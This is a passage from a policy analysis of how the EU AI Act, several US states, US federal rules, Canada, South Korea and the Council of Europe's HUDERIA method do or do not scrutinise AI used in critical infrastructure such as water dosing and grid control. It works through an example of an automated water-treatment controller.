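| Assessment before sale (Article 43) | Provider assesses itself | Provider assesses itself |
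| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Exempt | Deployer completes one before first use |
| Registration by the provider (Article 49) | National register | EU database |
| Registration of use by a public authority (Article 49) | Not in the EU database | EU database |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Excluded | Applies to decisions that significantly affect a person |
| Reporting of serious incidents (Article 73) | Only breaches of rights law, under the Commission's draft guidance | All kinds, but with the same limit for some central-government bodies |

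Both systems must therefore meet the same engineering requirements. The rules for them differ in what the operator must find out about the people affected, and in what those people and the authorities can learn about the system.

### The missing rights assessment

A fundamental rights impact assessment is a structured study of how a system could harm people's rights. The *Article 27* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists its contents. The deployer describes how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they face. The deployer also describes who will oversee the system and what it plans to do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale.

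Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, so it would probably cover the water company if it did not exclude the systems in point 2 of Annex III. To complete an assessment, the company would have to find out which customers could least cope with unsafe water, such as patients on home dialysis, and decide how to warn them. The company may do this anyway, but Article 27 does not require it.

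The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives the purpose of the assessment and mentions public services such as education, healthcare, social services and housing, but does not explain why infrastructure is excluded. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, writes that the assessment was missing from the Commission's original proposal, that the European Parliament added it, and that member states contested it. AlgoSoc, a research programme, quotes the Commission's original reasoning, which linked the protection of rights to reducing "erroneous or biased AI-assisted decisions" in fields such as education, employment and policing. Lawmakers may have excluded infrastructure because they thought of it as a matter of safety and of rights as a matter of decisions about individuals, but neither source proves this.

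The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes two examples of infrastructure AI causing reportable breaches of fundamental rights. In one, an AI system manages load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some electricity users to keep the rest of the grid running. The system uses data that tracks household income to decide whom to supply first, so it repeatedly cuts off poorer areas. In the other, a program that ranks water pipes for replacement uses a variable that correlates with the ethnicity of neighbourhoods, so some groups wait longer for safe water. Assessing in advance which groups each system would affect might have caught either problem.

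Secrecy about vulnerable sites is a weak justification for the exemption, because deployers send their full assessments to a regulator and do not have to publish them. Public authorities do have to register a summary of their findings, but lawmakers could have dropped that step for infrastructure, as they did for policing. Overlap with other law is a better argument, because resilience rules already require designated operators to assess threats to their services. But assessing what could interrupt the water supply is different from assessing whom the interruption would harm. Article 27 also handles overlap with data protection law without an exemption, by letting a deployer that has already done a data protection assessment refer to it or reuse parts of it.

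The supplier's risk management cannot fully replace the assessment either. AWO's *Opinion FRIAs AI Act* (2023), a legal opinion on an earlier draft of the Act, argues that suppliers can't fully assess how a system may threaten rights once someone is using it, so the two kinds of assessment complement each other. Article 9 also covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. For example, a supplier can make an alarm louder but may not know that one person covers three plants at night.

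There is still a case for the exemption, because a water company serves everyone in its area and its assessment might show little more than that everyone could be affected. A small utility's engineers could spend the time better on a backup valve. This case is strongest for the dosing controller, which treats all customers' water alike, and much weaker for load shedding, where the software helps choose who loses power. Lawmakers could have exempted the first kind of system and kept the duty for the second.

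### Explanations and registers

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can ask a deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them and that they think has harmed their health, safety or rights. The article excludes infrastructure systems. This exclusion makes no difference for the dosing controller, which makes no decisions about particular customers. It matters only when infrastructure AI helps make decisions about particular people, as a load-shedding program might when it cuts off a household.

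Security might justify some limits on the right to an explanation, since detailed explanations of load-shedding rules could help an attacker. But Article 86 separately allows EU or national law to restrict that right, so governments could have protected sensitive details without excluding the whole sector.

*What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, notes that anyone with grounds to think the Act has been breached, including a customer, can still complain to the market surveillance authority. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask that authority for documents it holds under the Act. However, the documents on the water controller would not normally include a rights assessment, and a customer may not know that the controller exists.

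The European Commission's *Article 49* page states that high-risk infrastructure systems must be registered "at national level" instead of in the EU database. The EU database is open to the public, apart from entries in certain security-relevant areas, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Article 49 does not require national registers to be open or specify what they must contain. The Commission's *Annex VIII* page details the information providers must submit, but only for systems registered under Article 49(1), which excludes infrastructure.

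The recital on registration, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, repeats the rule without giving a reason. The most likely reason is secrecy, because a public list of the AI products that protect power and water could help someone planning an attack, especially if it also named the public authorities using them. But lawmakers created a restricted section of the same database for policing and border control, visible only to the Commission and certain national authorities, and they could have put infrastructure there too.

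Separate registers make it harder to find every plant that uses a faulty product. If the supplier sells its controller in twelve countries and one regulator discovers that it overdoses in cold water, that regulator has no shared database listing the plants in the other eleven. It would have to rely on the supplier or on other authorities to find them.

A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exception must register even an infrastructure tool in the EU database, because Article 49(2) does not exempt the sector. In the few cases where the exception applies, the public could therefore look up a tool its provider considers low-risk but not one its provider considers high-risk. This is consistent with a policy of secrecy, since an attacker would learn little from a minor tool's entry, but it does not help residents who want to know about the systems that could harm them.

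### Reporting a failure

Under the AI Act, the loss of an essential service can count as a harm in itself for incident reporting, whereas high-risk classification depends on danger to people or property. Article 3(49) lists four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health, "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The second does not require anyone to be injured.

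To be reportable, a disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The European Commission's draft guidance lists signs of irreversibility, such as the need to rebuild physical infrastructure, contamination of water, or damage to a substation that would take years to repair. On this reading, water contaminated by a wrong chemical dose could qualify. A day-long regional blackout would not, unless it also caused another listed harm, such as a death. The Commission wants an initial report even if nobody can yet tell whether the disruption is irreversible.

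According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an infrastructure disruption within two days of learning of it, a death within ten, and most other serious incidents within 15. In the draft guidance, the Commission expects a deployer to tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer. An incident counts even if the AI's error caused it only indirectly, as when a physician acts on a wrong analysis, but the Commission excludes incidents caused by users' own unexpected mistakes. The supplier might try to rely on this exclusion if the operator missed the alarm at the water plant.

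Even so, the two-day rule may rarely apply to power or water. If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73(9) requires it to report only breaches of rights law. In the draft, the Commission concludes that this covers every infrastructure system under point 2, because two directives on resilience and cybersecurity already require reports of serious disruptions. A death or a contaminated supply would then be reported under those directives. Only breaches of rights, like the discriminatory load shedding, would be reported to the AI regulator, and the deployer would not have had to look for those beforehand.

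The Commission's reading does not fit Article 73(9) well. The article depends on whether the *provider* has equivalent duties, while the other directives mainly bind operators such as the water company. A software supplier may not be covered by either directive, and on the plain wording it would then still have to report a death or an irreversible disruption to the AI regulator. The aim of avoiding duplicate reports is sensible, though. Engineers in an emergency should not have to fill in two forms about the same burst main, and the other directives require a first warning within 24 hours, which is faster than the AI Act requires.

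The draft also seems inconsistent. Earlier, the Commission explains that when a provider learns that an operator has reported a severe disruption caused by the provider's AI, the event also counts as a serious incident under the Act if it is irreversible, and then describes the two-day report. That explanation has little practical use if no provider of an infrastructure system has to report a disruption.

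An AI incident report also triggers duties that a report about the disruption alone may not. The provider has to investigate the AI system, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the inquiry. The regulator has to act within seven days, and national authorities must notify the Commission. These steps matter most when other plants run the same model, because one operator can restore its own service without anyone fixing the software elsewhere. The Commission describes reporting as an "early warning system" for harmful patterns.

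The guidance is not final, so the Commission can still correct this. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025 and specifically asked about overlap with other reporting rules. The simplest remedy would be to let the operator file one report and have the authorities share it.

### When the duties begin

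The main duties for infrastructure AI start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's classification rules, technical requirements and duties for providers and deployers. It did not expressly postpone the articles on self-assessment, registration, explanations and incidents, but those articles depend on a system being high-risk, so they probably have no effect on infrastructure until the classification rules apply.

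Many high-risk systems will not have to comply even after the deadline. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends this grace period to new units of the same type and model. If a supplier lawfully sold or installed one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling others as long as the design stays the same.

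If the supplier installs its first dosing controller at a private water company in October 2027, then sells identical units to two other private companies in 2029 and 2035, the Act does not require risk management, logs or human oversight for any of the three. Nor does the supplier have to file an AI incident report if one of them contaminates a city's water. A competitor that installs its first controller in January 2028 must meet every requirement from the start, even if its product is no more dangerous.

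If the supplier intends the controller for use by public authorities, however, both the supplier and the authority must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2030. A waterworks run by a city department would therefore get the Act's protection, while a private company with the same controller might not. Article 111 does not specify whether a city-owned company counts as a public authority, whereas Article 27 expressly covers private entities that provide public services.

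Lawmakers said the grace period gives providers enough time and makes the rules clearer. This is a good reason to exempt equipment that is already running, because retrofitting a working plant is expensive and can introduce new faults, but it hardly justifies exempting a unit sold in 2035, when the supplier will have had eight years to prepare. EU product rules usually treat each unit as a separate product, even when a factory makes thousands of the same type. The recital is therefore unusually generous, and a court might read Article 111(2) more narrowly.

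Machine learning makes it harder to tell which units are the same. The models at Hwaseong learned from that plant's own records. A supplier might sell the same software to two plants but train it separately on data from each plant's river, and the two controllers would then give different doses for the same water. A regulator could treat them as one model because they share a design, or as two because the learned part, which determines the dose, differs.

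Retraining a controller after 2027 raises a similar problem. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change of design with a substantial modification. Changes to a learning system don't count as a substantial modification if its provider planned them at the first assessment, but a controller covered by the grace period never had one. If regulators treat retraining as a significant change, a supplier that adds data from a new flood will bring its controller under the full Act. Suppliers could avoid this by leaving the old model unchanged, so some might put off an update that would make the water safer.

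## What triggers scrutiny in the United States, South Korea and other countries

The EU's test depends on what the software is for and what would happen if it failed. Governments elsewhere have mostly chosen triggers that are easier to apply: whether the AI helps decide something about a person, whether a government agency uses it, which sector it works in, or whether it controls a critical facility, so the same system can meet one trigger but not another.

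Suppose a privately owned utility serving a city of 200,000 people installs the same closed-loop dosing controller as the European water company, and the only safeguard against a wrong dose is again an alarm that one operator may miss.

### A decision about a person

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, but the law never took effect. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. The replacement will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

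The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that "processes personal data" to produce an output used in a decision about an individual. The output must also materially influence a "consequential decision" about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.

The dosing controller does not meet the first condition because it works from the turbidity, temperature and acidity of river water, none of which is personal data. If the supplier added household meter readings to predict demand, the controller would still make no decision about any particular customer. Lawmakers also excluded activities relating to technologies for "system reliability", but did not define the phrase. It appears beside cybersecurity and spam filtering, so it may refer only to computer systems, though a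 utility could try to rely on it for pumps and power lines too.

Colorado's trigger may not cover even a decision to cut off one person's water. If the utility used AI to score customers' payment records and choose whose supply to cut off, the software would process personal data and affect individuals, but a private company's water service is not among the seven areas. A city waterworks might come under "essential government services", so customers' protection could depend on whether their supplier is public or private.

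Even if the law applied to the dosing controller, it would do little for the people who drink the water. A business must tell people that it uses AI in the decisions the law covers, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, let them correct their data and offer human review where "commercially reasonable". These rights help someone refused a loan, who can challenge the refusal and perhaps reverse it, but a resident who has drunk badly treated water has no decision to appeal. The original law also required impact assessments and risk-management programmes, which might have been a model for other sectors. The replacement requires neither, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new law, and the legislature provided $46,190 and four-tenths of a full-time post for the first year.

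Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses a similar trigger but binds only federal institutions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers administrative decisions, meaning any with "the potential to affect legal rights, privileges or interests". Departments typically make these when they provide services to individuals or businesses. The directive applies even if the software only assists an officer who makes the final decision.

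The directive does not cover a private utility, because a private utility is not a federal institution. Even if a federal department ran the plant, the directive probably would not apply, because the controller sets a coagulant dose for the water and does not make an administrative decision about a client's legal position.

Neither government deserves blame for this. Both wrote these rules to deal with unfair or unexplained decisions, which a person may never discover without a notice. Such a narrow rule leaves a serious gap only if nothing else covers physical systems.

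### Use by a government

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, comes much closer to covering the controller. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect human health and safety, "critical infrastructure or public safety", or other listed interests. Software can therefore qualify because of what it affects, even if it has no safety purpose.

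OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. These include safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, traffic control, industrial equipment whose movements could seriously injure someone, and the use of hazardous chemicals, which might cover chlorine. An official can rebut the presumption for a particular system only in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons.

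The memorandum applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an advisory tool can be high-impact, but only if its output is a "principal basis" for that decision. A solar forecast might not qualify if control-room staff weigh it against two others, but could if they consult nothing else. This distinction seems sensible, although applying it properly would require an agency to watch how its staff use the tool.

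OMB excludes systems that learn "solely by repeating an observed practice exactly as it was conducted". A supplier would have a weak case for applying this exclusion to a dosing model trained on operators' records, because the model has to predict doses for combinations of temperature and turbidity that no operator has faced.

If a federal agency ran the water plant, it would have to test the controller under realistic conditions, complete an impact assessment before switching it on, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop the controller review the assessment. It would then have to monitor the controller, train its operators and, when practicable, provide a fail-safe. OMB accepts that a person cannot always approve an urgent automatic action, such as triggering a safety mechanism. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and must stop using any high-impact system that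 does not comply. They can run limited pilots without meeting every requirement, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

The impact assessment is less suited to infrastructure than the trigger is. Agencies must consider effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but OMB does not specifically tell them to work out who would lose water or power if the system failed. A careful agency might cover this anyway when it sets out the system's risks, but one that only followed the list could write several pages about data protection and very little about people who depend on the supply, such as dialysis patients.

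None of this applies to private utilities. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the memorandum as applying primarily to government, not the private sector. The memorandum also does not cover city-run waterworks, because OMB directs only federal agencies. Two identical controllers could therefore get very different scrutiny if one served a federal site and the other a neighboring city.

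Governments have practical reasons to begin with their own systems. OMB could impose these rules on agencies by memorandum, without waiting for Congress, and agencies can ask suppliers for documents and test results that other buyers might later use. But the utility's customers would benefit only if the utility asked for the same material.

### A listed sector

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its definition of "high-impact" AI lists energy supply and "drinking water production processes" first and also includes transport, according to a translation in Pháp luật và Phát triển, a Vietnamese legal publication.

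*AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the South Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, explains that a system must meet two conditions. It must be used in a listed sector, and it must be likely to have a significant impact on, or pose risks to, life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The assessor considers how essential the threatened right is, how far the AI increases the risk, and the system's purpose, benefits and how it works in context.

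The dosing controller meets the first condition and should meet the second, since people need safe water to live and a single alarm is a poor safeguard. An independent shut-off valve would weaken that case, as it would in the EU. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a checklist for businesses, suggests asking whether the AI affects "safety or quality decisions" in making drinking water, which the controller does by choosing the dose.

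The word "production" may leave a gap. Software that controls pressure in the pipes beyond the plant, such as the distribution system that a South Korean research institute has developed, could affect just as many people without being part of production. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a guideline with criteria and examples for each sector, and a procedure in which the ministry confirms whether a system is high-impact and can consult experts first. A company unsure whether its distribution software qualifies could use that procedure, but it normally makes the first judgement itself.

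Officials have also described high-impact AI more narrowly than the definition does. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes it as "fully automated systems" in critical sectors. This narrower description makes no difference to the dosing controller, which is fully automated. It would exclude a tool that recommends doses to an operator, although the published two-part test contains no such exclusion.

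#### What the Korean Act requires

According to Bae, Kim & Lee, a business that offers products or services using high-impact AI must tell users in advance. It must also manage risks, protect users, explain the AI's outputs and training data, provide for human intervention where necessary and keep records. The supplier of the dosing software would have these duties. It is less certain whether the utility would, because it sells water and its customers never use the AI themselves. A Korean guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, is of little help to a waterworks because its worked example concerns recruitment.

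The Act's provision on impact assessment covers infrastructure, unlike the EU's, but it is weak. Article 35, quoted in the South Korean guideline *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), requires a business only to "endeavour" to assess in advance how high-impact AI will affect people's fundamental rights, so a company that tries and gives up has arguably complied. According to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, an assessment under the draft decree would cover who could be affected, including groups with particular characteristics, which of their rights are at stake, and how far the social and economic effects could reach. These are roughly the right subjects for a water controller.

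Article 35 also directs state bodies to give priority to products that have been through an assessment. This preference could matter more than the duty itself, because public bodies run the Korean plants that already use AI dosing. Suppliers that want to sell to them would have a commercial reason to carry out an assessment. A private utility could still buy a cheaper product that had not been assessed.

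The fines are small. Bae, Kim & Lee put the maximum at 30 million won, about $20,000, for breaches such as failing to give users notice or ignoring a corrective order. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists refusing a government inspection. A utility that managed its risks badly would therefore probably be fined only after the ministry had found the problem and ordered a correction, and the utility had refused to make it.

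The US International Trade Administration reports a grace period of at least one year in 2026, during which the ministry will generally defer both investigations and fines under South Korea's AI Act, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The ministry can therefore act after contaminated water has killed someone, but the exception does not help it find the faulty controller beforehand. The ministry's own documents describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. A civil society report from APC (2025) records further objections, including the narrow scope of high-impact AI and inadequate remedies for the people it affects.

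The government argues that businesses need time to learn whether the law covers them, and it has set up a help desk to help them find out. That is a fair reason to delay fines for paperwork, but a weaker one for suspending ordinary investigations in the water sector, where there are few operators and an inspector could learn a lot by visiting them.

### AI in control of a critical facility

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies when a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls a critical infrastructure facility "in whole or in part". The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) counts water treatment plants, pump stations, power substations, dams and railway tracks as such facilities, whether public or private. The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025).

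The private utility seems to fit exactly, but a system counts as critical AI only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which Montana's lawmakers did not define. In Colorado the term means a decision about a consumer. If a court borrowed that meaning, Montana's law would not cover the dosing controller or nearly any other system that runs a physical plant. A court would probably avoid a reading that left the infrastructure provision with almost no effect, and would probably treat a dose that affects a city's water as consequential.

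They also excluded much the same four kinds of work as the EU's Article 6(3) exception, such as narrow procedural tasks. Another exclusion covered systems that answer questions or make recommendations in ordinary language under an acceptable use policy. A chatbot that advised operators on doses could therefore escape the scrutiny applied to a conventional controller, even though cybersecurity agencies trust language models less for such work.

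If the Act does cover the utility, the company need only develop a risk management policy that is "reasonable" and "considers" guidance from NIST, the International Organization for Standardization or another recognised body. The Act does not require the company to follow that guidance, test the controller or install a backup. The policy is due "after deploying the system", with no deadline, so the controller could deliver a bad dose before the policy exists. The Act names no regulator to receive or review the policy and sets no penalty for failing to write one. It also accepts a plan prepared under federal requirements instead.

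As introduced, Montana Legislature's *SB 212* required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to have a fallback plan that they reviewed and tested every year. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement and left only the policy. Yet the dosing utility probably most needs the ability to run its plant by hand, which waterworks that have recently automated may still have.

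The rest of the Act requires state and local measures that restrict the private use of computing resources, and so infringe on property or free expression, to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Computing resources include sensors, software and control tools, so if a Montana county required manual backup at every AI-controlled plant, a private utility could use the Act to challenge the rule. The county would have a good answer, since the Act lists protecting the public as a kind of compelling interest and specifically mentions risk policies for infrastructure. But it would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work, which takes money and expert evidence.

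#### California's attempt at human approval

California considered requiring people to approve the actions of AI used in critical infrastructure. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) reproduces successive versions of the bill. The earliest declared an intention to stop AI from making or carrying out any plan on critical infrastructure. By July 2025 the bill instead required a human to monitor such AI systems in real time and approve each proposed action before the system carried it out. The bill's author argued, in an analysis for the California State Assembly, that no standard approach to human oversight existed and that practices varied by sector.

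The July version covered water systems but applied only to state agencies, so it would not have bound the private utility. The approval rule also suited closed-loop control poorly, because nobody could properly approve a new dose every few minutes. The drafters therefore let agencies review the AI's actions periodically if prior approval would be substantially disruptive. That exception was sensible, but it would have lifted the prior-approval requirement for many of the fast, automatic systems that prompted the bill.

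An earlier version would have been more useful to the private utility's customers because it required "any entity" whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure to report serious AI failures to the state. These included significant disruptions lasting more than an hour and failures that needed manual intervention to prevent harm. The EU counts an infrastructure disruption as a serious incident only if it is irreversible, so California would have learned of many more failures, including near misses. The deadlines ran from four hours, for an urgent continuing threat, to 14 days. The maximum penalty was $500 for each week of delay, a trivial amount for a large company.

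Legislators dropped the reporting duty, and on 13 August 2026 a committee held the rest of the bill, which in practice ended its chances in the 2025–26 session.

### Comparing the four triggers

| Trigger | Is the private dosing controller covered? | What the trigger misses | Where it may add needless work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision about a person (Colorado, Canada) | No | Failures that harm everyone through the same water or power supply | Notices for decisions that people already understand and can appeal |
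| Government use (US federal agencies) | No | Private and city utilities | Agency systems that have reliable backups but count as high-impact |
| Listed sector (South Korea) | Very probably, at least for the supplier | Systems just outside the listed activity | Self-assessment of minor tools in energy and water |
| Control of a facility (Montana) | Probably, if a dose is a "consequential decision" | Forecasts and warnings that mislead an operator | Policies for AI that controls only a harmless part of a plant |

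The needless work is fairly small in most of these cases. A Korean company can rule out a meter-reading scheduler in an afternoon, and a Montana policy for a harmless system could be two pages long. California's approval rule was more burdensome because it would have interfered with the process itself, possibly when speed mattered.

South Korea's trigger is the best of the four for infrastructure. It covers the right industries but also requires a judgement about danger, so a system's sector alone does not trigger scrutiny. OMB imposes better duties, requiring testing before use and review by someone who did not build the system. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring every operator in a listed sector to assess what would happen if its AI failed, and requiring testing only where failure would cause serious harm. No government discussed here does this for private utilities.

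Coverage should also depend less on whether an AI system is in control than it does in Montana. A flood forecast that leads an operator to leave a dose unchanged can do as much damage as a controller that leaves it unchanged automatically. But covering every forecast would be expensive, and operators do reject some bad advice. OMB's "principal basis" test is a reasonable compromise if somebody checks how much staff rely on the tool.

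### Can sector regulators do the job?

Water regulators already set limits for tap water, and a utility that breaches them is at fault whether a person or a model chose the dose. Many people in industry would therefore say that a waterworks needs none of these laws. As with trains and aircraft in the EU, a separate AI regulator might only duplicate the work of people who know the industry better. This is a strong argument for giving the work to the sector regulator but a weaker one for having no rule about AI, because limits on tap water reveal a controller's failure only after it has happened.

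In Australia, the sector approach can work without an AI trigger. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that operators subject to the country's infrastructure law must identify material risks to their assets and minimise or eliminate them as far as reasonably practicable. If the private utility fell under that duty, it would have to consider a dangerous controller, whatever the supplier called the product. However, the cyber part of the programme concentrates on intrusion, misuse and unauthorised control, so an operator would have to recognise a model that miscalculates a dose on its own under one of the other kinds of hazard.

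US federal guidance for infrastructure owners is broader but voluntary. According to Gilbert + Tobin, CISA sorted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI into ten categories, with performance optimisation among the four most common. CISA's guidelines recommend that operators carry out an impact assessment when they buy or deploy AI, and decide which systems need human supervision. The firm complains that the guidelines lack concrete technical guidance, but a utility would still learn more about its controller by following them than by complying with Montana's Act.

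A regulator also needs powers. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The Promise and Peril of AI* lists changes that a Texas Senate committee recommended for water systems, including authority for the state's technology department to assess their cybersecurity and a duty to report security incidents that disrupt operations. The need for these recommendations suggests that existing oversight was limited. The proposals deal with AI as a weapon for attackers, so a utility might not have to report a disruption that its own AI caused. Sector oversight is enough for the dosing controller only where the regulator can inspect the controller and has someone who understands it.

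According to Enterprise DNA, a business website, the US Department of Justice joined the lawsuit against Colorado's original AI Act and argued that it conflicted with federal authority and the constitution. The Act concerned decisions about individuals, so a ruling against it would not by itself decide whether a state may regulate AI in waterworks, but it could discourage other states from trying.

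A single national rule would help suppliers, because they sell the same controller in many states and small differences in paperwork cost them money. But OMB's memorandum does not bind private utilities, and CISA's guidance is voluntary. If the federal government overrode state AI laws without replacing them, a private utility in Montana would no longer even have to write a policy.

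## How human rights impact assessments screen infrastructure AI

A utility can use a human rights impact assessment to study whom its software could harm, even if no AI law covers the utility. The assessment can examine any AI system, including one that is neither a safety device nor used to make decisions about individuals. The EU's AI Act exempts infrastructure from its own required assessment, but operators can still do one voluntarily. A full assessment takes time and expertise, so the process normally begins with triage to decide which systems get one.

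The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has designed a method for assessing the human rights impact of AI, called HUDERIA. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains a general method, which the organisation's Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025, and detailed screening resources, which the committee approved on 25 February 2026. None of it is binding, so public bodies and companies can use all of it, adapt it or take only the parts they want.

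### From scoping to triage

HUDERIA begins with a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), followed by consultation with the people affected, a detailed assessment and a plan to reduce the harms. All the screening happens in COBRA, which covers scoping, risk factors, impact mapping and triage, in that order. Suppose the private utility that serves 200,000 people applies COBRA to its dosing controller, whose only safeguard is still an alarm that one operator may miss.

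During scoping, the utility's team records what the controller is for, what data it uses and how much people intervene in its operation. The team also lists who could be affected, which here means everyone who drinks the water. It pays particular attention to especially vulnerable people, such as home dialysis patients and babies fed on formula.

The team then looks for risk factors, which the Council of Europe defines as conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. Its lists cover the setting in which the AI will work, its design and how people will use it. Several would apply to the controller, which plays a significant role in a place where a malfunction could interrupt a service or cause an accident, and whose data could shift suddenly when the river floods. The lists also include operators who lack the training to step in, and human oversight that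 is "illusory" because people have come to rely on the software, as could easily happen with one operator and one alarm.

In the mapping step, the team works out which rights the controller could affect and gives each possible harm an initial rating on four variables:

- scale, meaning how serious the harm would be
- scope, meaning how many people it would reach and for how long
- reversibility, meaning how far those people could return to their previous situation
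- probability, meaning how likely the harm is.

Severity combines scale, scope and reversibility. Badly treated water can cause harm ranging in scale from a stomach upset to death, and its scope could be the whole city. Most people would recover fully, but some might not. Staff at the utility can say little about the probability until someone has studied the plant.

In triage, the team uses these ratings to decide whether to go on to consultation and a detailed assessment, reject the controller, or end the assessment because the risk is too low to justify more work. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* overview page, this step is meant to avoid burdening systems that pose little risk.

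The team must also ask whether existing technology would do the job better and how much risk the AI adds. The answers can favour the AI controller, because slow manual dosing after a storm also puts people at risk.

HUDERIA's scope suits infrastructure better than that of most of the laws. It covers "decision making or actions", so a change in a chemical dose counts even though the controller makes no decision about any particular customer. It has no list of designated operators, and a provider cannot avoid coverage by describing its product as an efficiency tool. Whether infrastructure AI gets a full assessment depends instead on the screening team's judgement.

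### Where infrastructure AI can drop out

To help with mapping, the Council of Europe provides Resource F, a list of sectors and the rights that AI in each is likely to affect. Public and private services have separate rows.

| Row in Resource F | Areas of concern |
|---|---|
| Public infrastructure, including energy management and public transport | Physical and mental integrity, health, equality, privacy, belief, property, children, environment |
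| Private energy management | Equality and non-discrimination |
| Private vehicle manufacturing and transport infrastructure | Physical liberty and movement, equality, environment |
| Private environmental and waste management | Physical and mental integrity, health, equality, privacy, environment |

Private energy management is the only row in the resource with a single area of concern. A team using this row at a private grid company would rightly ask whether a load-shedding program cuts off poorer districts more often, but the row would not prompt them to ask whether a blackout could kill someone who depends on a ventilator. A power cut does the same harm whoever owns the grid, so the difference between the private and public rows is hard to justify. The narrower scope may reflect a focus on billing and tariffs, but the resource does not explain it.

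The row for private transport also omits physical integrity, although a faulty traffic-light controller could cause a fatal crash. It does include "physical liberty and security", but the Council of Europe explains that area mainly in terms of arrest, detention and human trafficking.

Neither the public-sector list nor the private-sector list includes water supply. A city waterworks could reasonably use the public infrastructure row, and a private water company could use the row for environmental and waste management. Both rows include physical integrity and health, so a private water company that chose this row would get better prompts than a private electricity company, even though electricity is listed.

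There is a good answer to much of this. The Council of Europe calls its lists illustrative and asks teams to read Resource F alongside a fuller description of each right. Several of its risk-factor questions would also catch infrastructure:

- Question A.1.1 asks whether the AI will play a significant role in a high-impact context, and gives transport as an example.
- Question A.1.2 asks the same about high-impact functions in any sector.
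- Question A.2.1 treats heavy regulation as a possible sign that a sector is high-impact, which should bring in most grids and waterworks.
- Question B.3.2 asks about the risks of replacing a system that is critical infrastructure, including outages.

An experienced grid engineer would think of blackouts even if one row of a table left them out, but a checklist matters most to people without that experience, such as data scientists at a software supplier. The examples that accompany the risk-factor questions would not help them much either. They include a surgical robot, a recruitment tool, a bank's credit model and several systems for benefits and policing, but nothing that runs a power grid, a waterworks or a set of traffic lights. Someone learning the method from these examples would mostly learn to look for decisions about individuals.

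Question B.3.2 is also narrower than it first appears, because it concerns only the change from an old system to a new one. It applies to a waterworks that switches from manual dosing to a learned controller. But a forecasting tool added on an extra screen in a grid control room replaces nothing, so the team could answer "no" and go to the next question.

Such a tool might also seem too remote from harm. Under question C.7.1, AI that takes decisions or "substantially" informs them may carry more risk than AI that gives only "peripheral support". A team could call a grid forecast peripheral because the control-room staff make the decision, much as the European Commission reasoned in its draft guidelines. Whether the team is right depends on how much the staff rely on the forecast, as under the US "principal basis" test, but few teams would observe a control room at work to find this out for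 a preliminary screen.

The widest gap is in triage. The Council of Europe says that a team could end the process if the impacts it has found are "insignificant or unlikely". Infrastructure engineers work hard to make the worst failures rare, so a team could honestly judge that a failure able to kill hundreds of people is unlikely, and stop for that reason alone. The process would then end before the consultation, in which hospitals or patients might have explained what they could not survive, and before the mitigation plan, which is supposed to include dates for reviewing the system.

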